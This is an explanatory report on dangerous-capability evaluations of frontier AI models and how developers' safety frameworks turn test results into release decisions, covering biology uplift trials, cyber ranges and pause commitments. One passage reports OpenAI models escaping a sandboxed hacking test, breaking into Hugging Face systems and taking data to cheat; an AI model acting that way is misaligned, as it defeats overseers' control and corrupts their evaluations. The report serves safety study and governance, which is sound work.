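# Dangerous capability evaluations and the decision to release an AI model: testing existing systems or preparing for future ones

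## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what counts as releasing a model?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI companies run these tests on their newest models, as do a few government institutes and independent groups. The companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. People in the field have long disagreed about which models the tests are for. Many early evaluators thought existing models were mostly harmless and treated the tests as preparation for larger models. Others thought the tests should focus on models already in use, either because those models were already doing harm or because nobody could forecast later models well enough.

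### How developers make a frontier model

The tests mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability of their time. These models are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training algorithm, not a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little to reduce the model's mistakes.

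The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training task can be very simple. OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, trained its 2019 model GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model also learned to do some translation and summarising.

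In the second stage, post-training, developers shape this raw ability by training the model further on examples of the work they want it to do. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores can come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

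According to the same report, most advances over the past decade came from larger training runs. A network with more parameters can represent more patterns, and more data gives it more of them to learn. GPT-2 had over ten times as many parameters as its predecessor and was trained on over ten times as much data. More recently, developers have gained more from post-training and from letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

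More computation has tended to raise models' general ability, but developers cannot predict which particular skills will come with it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a company could train a model with skills in deception, hacking or weapons design without intending to. This is the basic reason for testing a finished model.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

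Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, set out much of the vocabulary that evaluators still use. They considered harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and distinguished a model's capability to cause such harm from its propensity to do so.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A model may therefore be able to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrain from doing so.

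How well a model's safeguards work is a separate question from what the model can do. Safeguards are the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on who gets access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates tests of safeguards from tests of maximal capability in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Evaluators measure maximal capability when the model is at its most powerful, typically after it has learned to follow instructions and before the developer has added guardrails.

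If a model refuses when an evaluator asks how to grow a dangerous virus, that is some evidence that its safeguards work against that wording, but hardly any evidence that it lacks the knowledge. To test for the knowledge, the evaluator needs a version without the refusal training, which researchers call a "helpful-only" model. To test the safeguards, the evaluator has to attack them, for instance by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Such attacks often work. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, cite a competition that found over 60,000 successful exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already on the market. To test a model's tendency to misbehave, evaluators give it an opportunity to do so, without asking it to, and watch what happens.

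A test of a model's abilities can also provide evidence about its tendencies. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of some of its models in an isolated environment. The models escaped, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, describes the episode as a case of dangerous ability and unintended behaviour compounding each other.

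Shevlane and colleagues proposed a practical rule that assumes the worst about a model's tendencies. Under this rule, a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. The rule gives ability some priority, because whether a model's refusals hold matters much less if it really cannot do the harmful thing.

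An impressive skill need not be dangerous. Musheno's criterion is whether the skill "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For most people, the main obstacle to enriching uranium is getting centrifuges, which a model can't supply by explaining the process. The same explanation could be more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry. Evaluators therefore start from a threat model, a description of who could use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps.

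### What evaluators usually test for

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in 2023, including persuasion and political strategy. The industry has since settled on a shorter list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) names weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and autonomous AI research as the typical subjects, and adds that some developers also test for deception and the ability to undermine human control.

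- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model coaches someone with basic scientific training through the laboratory work needed to produce a pathogen, including what to do when a step fails.
- **Cyberattack.** A model finds an unknown flaw in a company's software, writes the code to exploit it and works its way through the company's network.
- **Autonomous action.** A model earns money online, rents computers with it and runs further copies of itself on them, with no person in charge.
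- **AI research.** A model designs and runs the experiments that produce a more capable successor.

The ability to do AI research counts as a dangerous capability even though machine learning experiments don't hurt anyone directly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that automated research could improve AI systems faster than human evaluators can follow, and could leave people without a real understanding of the research.

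### From internal use to open weights

Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it. Many writers call this "deployment", but companies also deploy models internally, for instance as programming assistants for their own engineers. Internal deployment can go on for some time before a release, or without one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged degrees of release on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table gives a simplified version, with some examples from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

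| Form | Who can use the model | Example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | A coding assistant for the company's engineers | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Limited access | Selected partners or testers | The larger GPT-2 models in mid-2019 | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Public access, free or paid | Anyone who signs up, through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests | ChatGPT, Claude 4 | Yes |
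| Public access with further training | Customers who adapt the model to their own needs on the developer's servers | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Open-weight release | Anyone, on their own computers | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No |

In practice, the main distinction between kinds of release is whether the weights leave the developer's control. While the weights stay on its servers, the developer can monitor how the model is used, cut off a customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once they are public, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Limiting downloads to trusted people is an unreliable middle option. Solaiman cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through its own servers in 2022, but whose weights leaked 12 days later.

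"Yes" in the last column also needs qualifying, because withdrawing a model does not undo what people have already done with it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reversibility helps mainly with harms that build up gradually, and much less with sudden and severe ones. Abilities can also spread without a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can spread advanced abilities even from closed models.

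Keeping a model inside the company does not remove every risk. People with few resources can generally misuse a model only if it is widely available, but a model could do harm before release if it acts in unexpected ways or if a foreign intelligence service steals its weights.

How long one company's caution can limit access to a dangerous ability depends partly on what other developers release. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that is right, an ability that first appears behind filters and account checks may be available without them within a year.

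### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

Release became a prominent safety question in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and declined to publish the full version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters, while the largest had 1.5 billion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that month that hinting at dangers without substantiating them carried its own risks.

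OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November. Between releases, it monitored online forums where people organised disinformation and harassment, and gave four research institutions access to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 on the forums but no sign of anyone directly doing so, and the people discussing it showed little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums revealed little about the most capable adversaries, because state-backed groups do not plan in public ones. Meanwhile outsiders had built similar models, and one group had published theirs, so withholding the original achieved less over time.

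OpenAI's procedure was rough by later standards. It withheld the model first, gathered most of its evidence afterwards, and had not decided in advance what level of ability would settle whether to release it. In Solaiman's survey of models from 2018 to 2022, openness was the norm until GPT-2, after which large companies mostly kept their more powerful language models closed. Safety was probably only part of the reason, since a company that sells access to its model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

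OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 was also partly practice for future models. In justifying it, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing such work.

### The model under test and the model to come

A dangerous-capability evaluation can inform a decision about the model being tested. It can also help people prepare for future models, by providing evidence of where abilities are heading and practice in measuring them. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can interact with an existing model directly but have to infer a future model's abilities from those of existing models.

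The same results can look good for one purpose and bad for the other. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the earliest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the latest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps.

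This was fairly reassuring for someone deciding in February 2026 whether to release Opus 4.6. On average the model got less than a third of the way, and no model had taken over the network. But ten times as much computation improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker could buy that computation without any special skill. Still, evaluators who doubted the result could run the same model again with more computation or better tools.

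The same numbers were alarming for someone planning for the next model, because the average had risen nearly sixfold in eighteen months. When a model would complete all 32 steps of the attack depended on how progress continued, which no test could establish. A straight line through the first and last averages reaches 32 steps in 2030, while steady percentage growth reaches it in early 2027. A single run can reach 32 steps before the average does, and one did almost immediately. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

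A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability does not always require a new release. A test result applies directly only to the version tested, so extending it even to the next version of the same model takes some inference.

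## How does a test result become a decision to release, restrict or withhold a model?

Before a test score can affect a decision about release, a developer has to choose which abilities to worry about, how much ability is too much, what it will do if a model reaches that level, and who makes the final decision. Many large developers have published these choices in a frontier safety policy. METR, an independent organisation that tests models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some laws now require developers to publish such a policy, but each company still writes its own.

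### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps from a concern about an ability to a published decision. The first step is a threat model. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure the ability and describe a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

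Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these conditions. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret. The threat models therefore determine which abilities can hold up a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

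OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production of a threat without human intervention |
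| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or invents and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that OpenAI needed in 2024 |

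Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available.

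Besides new products, OpenAI must test agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. It must test an existing model again when it significantly changes the terms of the model's release, for instance by publishing the weights. If its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before it is finished, OpenAI tests a version from partway through training.

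OpenAI staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. It also weighs the quality of the tests and whatever else it knows, so it can still decide that a model scoring above the chosen mark has not crossed the threshold.

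OpenAI can still release a model rated High, but it must protect the weights against theft and, for biology and cybersecurity, have safeguards against misuse in place before release. Staff list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to a safeguard, and estimate the remaining risk. They might argue that the model's refusals hold up under attack, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people will get access. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions.

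After testing a model, a developer can decide to release it but restrict some of its uses. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would soon make GPT-6 Astra broadly available. Because the model had exceptional hacking ability, only a small group of testers would at first be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. An employee who suspects a breach can report it and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice.

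For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found and why it decided to release the model, along with the safeguards if the model rated High or above. It may redact details to protect safety or its intellectual property. Outsiders usually read this information after the model is out, in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model.

### The unfinished rules for Critical models

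OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model rated Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards. It committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had, and expected to update the framework before a model reached the Critical level.

On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, judged its safeguards sufficient, and released the model two days later.

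The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework was still in force. OpenAI had by then described Astra's safeguards publicly, so it could argue that it had specified them, but it never defined what would count as specifying them. OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, as Axios also reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and said it was working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Safety* listing shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

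### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer also needs a rule for doubtful cases. One possible rule is to release the model unless tests show it is dangerous. Anyone who wants extra protections then has to produce evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. The alternative is to add protections unless tests rule out danger, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model without them.

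Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a rise of 15 percentage points in novices' chances of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure. It runs a trial and estimates the rise at 10 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 18. This result neither shows that the rise reaches 15 points nor rules it out. The developer would therefore release the model as it is under the rule "release unless tests show danger", but add protections under the rule "add protections unless tests rule danger out". The two rules lead to the same decision only if the whole range lies on one side of 15, and a larger trial might narrow the range enough for that.

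The choice of rule also affects a company's incentive to test thoroughly. Under "release unless tests show danger", a company that tests badly finds little and releases sooner. If the company has to rule danger out, bad tests leave it unsure how dangerous the model is, and it has to pay for protections that the model may not need.

Those protections also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Stopping development in response to a doubtful result is much more disruptive than adding a filter. This may be why OpenAI responded to its doubts about Astra in August with tighter controls and a partial pause.

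OpenAI says that, "out of an abundance of caution", it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The Preparedness Framework does not require the Safety Advisory Group to do this in future. The burden of proof is clearer at the safeguards stage, where the group must be confident that the protections are good enough before it recommends release.

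Ruling out danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Its policy at the time required a detailed argument about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed that threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.6 had not, but acknowledged that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was sensible, because the report was useful whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

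### How the other companies' frameworks compare

The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also connect dangerous abilities to protections, but their thresholds differ. The table compares their thresholds for helping less expert people with biological weapons. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries follow the versions that METR compared in December 2025, and the Anthropic entry follows the 8 July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

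| Developer | Whom the model would have to help, and with what | Compared with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | People with a basic technical background, to create known threats | The tools of 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not specified | Keep up its present protections or better ones |
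| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release and development |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill, to succeed at complex laboratory work | What the model "uniquely" makes possible | Stop development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |

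How dangerous a model appears depends a good deal on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the tools of 2021 attributes to each new model everything that chatbots have added since. If a company instead measured only what its model adds to those already on the market, a very capable model could look harmless.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the minimum abilities a model would need for each. Its list is broader than OpenAI's and includes harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta's list covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so the ability to automate AI research would not by itself bring a model to any threshold.

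The companies also differ on when they must test. METR found that developers typically promise evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment. Anthropic first promised to test every three months, then extended the interval to six months in 2024. Under its 2026 policy, the main document is a Risk Report that assesses all of Anthropic's models as of its publication date, with updates on individual models between reports.

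METR found some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but this can mean an internal committee, a board or an outside reviewer. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust scrutinise Anthropic's reasoning but not veto a release.

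### Anthropic's promise to pause

The biggest recent change to any of these frameworks concerns what a company does if its safeguards are not ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

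Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February, after more than two years under the old one. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself, but it has promised to try to follow them where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

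What Anthropic recommends for every developer and what it plans to do itself differ most for the most capable models. Once AI can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause catastrophe. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its internal development closely, improve the tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, and produce a Risk Report with outside review. It could complete this plan and still be unable to make that argument.

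Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on all developers together, so if one pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also thought it was too early to specify precisely which tests would show that a model was dangerous or which protections would be enough.

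A company has some reason not to pause alone, because its pause does little good if rivals release equally dangerous models a few months later. But every developer can make this argument, and if each waits until the others are bound to pause, nobody pauses, even if all would prefer a joint pause to a race. The argument also depends on how much a pause would set the company back. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, without waiting for its competitors. It reported great cost and delays. One company can clearly pause for a few weeks, but this is weak evidence about whether it could pause for a year.

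OpenAI's framework deals with the same problem more narrowly. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic made its change before any rival's actions had forced it to.

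After readers of the new policy asked whether Anthropic could still pause, the company added a clarification in April 2026 that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks it appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders less assurance than a promise to pause. The old promise would have mattered most when pausing was expensive, because that is when a company with a free choice is least likely to pause.

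### Vague thresholds and room for discretion

Most of these frameworks base the decision on qualitative terms like "meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficiently". METR noted that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, instead rely heavily on numerical scores. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young.

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it significantly easier for a person with little skill to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI's definition of High is similar, and OpenAI may release a High model with the right safeguards.

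Precise thresholds are hard to write, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computation they use and triple the efficiency of their methods, for a gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant doubling the speed of progress in this sense, because readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

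OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator. By the time anyone can confirm it, the acceleration it is meant to warn of has been going on for months. OpenAI's earlier warning sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that leaves a lot to judgement.

Numerical thresholds have problems too. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company then built a new test from more recent flaws because it was worried that some of the older ones had been in the model's training data. A framework that used a fixed ExploitBench score as its threshold would have needed rewriting. Some discretion is therefore probably unavoidable, so it matters who exercises it and who checks their decisions.

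At present the companies mostly check themselves. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and admitted to several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, but it was also the only judge of how serious they were. It decided that none of them had made its models meaningfully less safe, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

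A company can also change the rules. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions were clarifications, but others narrowed a requirement. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to cover.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, which its author thinks "isn't much of a commitment". The author was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, because only that category triggers safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's intentions. A model rated High only for AI research would not trigger them, even though it might be helping to build its own successor. The author also pointed out that OpenAI says very little about the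 tests in the framework. Readers have to consult the system cards to find out what a High or Critical rating is based on.

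## What do the tests measure, and how close is that to real harm?

A rating of High or Critical usually rests on several kinds of test, some much easier to run than others. A computer can give a new model hundreds of exam questions and mark the answers. Testing whether the model helps people in a laboratory takes dozens of volunteers and several months. Developers therefore have many exam scores and few laboratory results, although the laboratory tests are much closer to the harm they are worried about.

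### Biology on paper

The cheapest biology tests are written questions. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model answers practical questions about laboratory work with viruses by picking every correct statement from a list. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that by 2025 the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

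A score like this measures how well the model answers questions that experts wrote in technical language, with the relevant facts included. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter, or whether to believe the model's answer.

To measure practical help, researchers run uplift trials. They compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools that existed before it, usually the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

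U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. But the ratio means little without its baseline. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a ratio of 3, but the second adds twenty times as many successful people.

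In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy out of ten. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

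In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial on a more specific task, writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Both scores had a margin of 13 points either way. Zhang and colleagues note that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stricter protections, and that earlier trials had very small samples of around 8 to 10 people. One unusually able participant can noticeably move the average of a group that size.

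Zhang and colleagues ran their own comparison with 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on the longest biology problems. Ten people without a technical background alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who could program, each worked either only with the models or only without them. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

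On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using the internet scored 22%. The models often scored higher when they answered alone, so the participants were not getting all the help they could have had. About 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so the models' refusals were not the main obstacle.

The advantage disappeared on one long virology problem, where the internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. The researchers had given both groups the most important scientific paper on the subject, so perhaps the models helped on other problems largely by finding and explaining the right sources. But this result is weak evidence, because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions for the problem.

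AISI found a similar effect on a more practical writing task, producing a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with non-experts using only the internet. By 2026, there was good evidence that models help beginners write better answers and plans.

### Biology at the bench

Someone with a good plan must still be able to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 people had only the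 internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a stand-in that does not cause disease.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

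Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and making the trial big enough to detect it. The interval Hong and colleagues found excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, which could matter a good deal if many people were trying.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with models had a higher completion rate than people without them. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis only after completion rates turned out to be low, so it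 deserves less weight than the main result.

Large gains on written tasks became small ones in the lab partly because some of the skill is physical. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners lacked the knowledge to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping.

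Errors at individual steps also make long procedures hard to complete. Suppose a beginner gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 80% of the time and can't repeat a step. The beginner would complete the whole procedure only 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). If help from a model raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the beginner would complete it 35% of the time, which gives some reason for concern about better models.

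The trial covered only part of the path to a biological weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. It would be unethical to have beginners make and release a dangerous pathogen, so researchers use safe tasks as proxies. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. It is therefore an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one, that someone who does better at the harmless version would also do better at the harmful one.

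Trials with beginners are also weak evidence of what trained people could do, because trained people can spot a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which specialists used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The work required expert knowledge and a well-equipped laboratory, so it shows little about what a beginner could do.

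Finally, the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of December 2026. Any large trial will have this problem, because companies release new models faster than researchers can plan, run and analyse one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results of past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its exam scores, and saving new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. This would be much quicker, but it works only if the relationship between exam scores and practical help is stable. So far, exam results have been much more alarming than laboratory results.

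### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

Cyberattack tests are closer to real harm, because a model can carry out a whole attack itself, on the same kinds of software that companies use. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve hidden text. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

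Each puzzle tests one skill. A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its 32-step attack takes place on a range called The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, up from 9.8 when it was given less computation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack.

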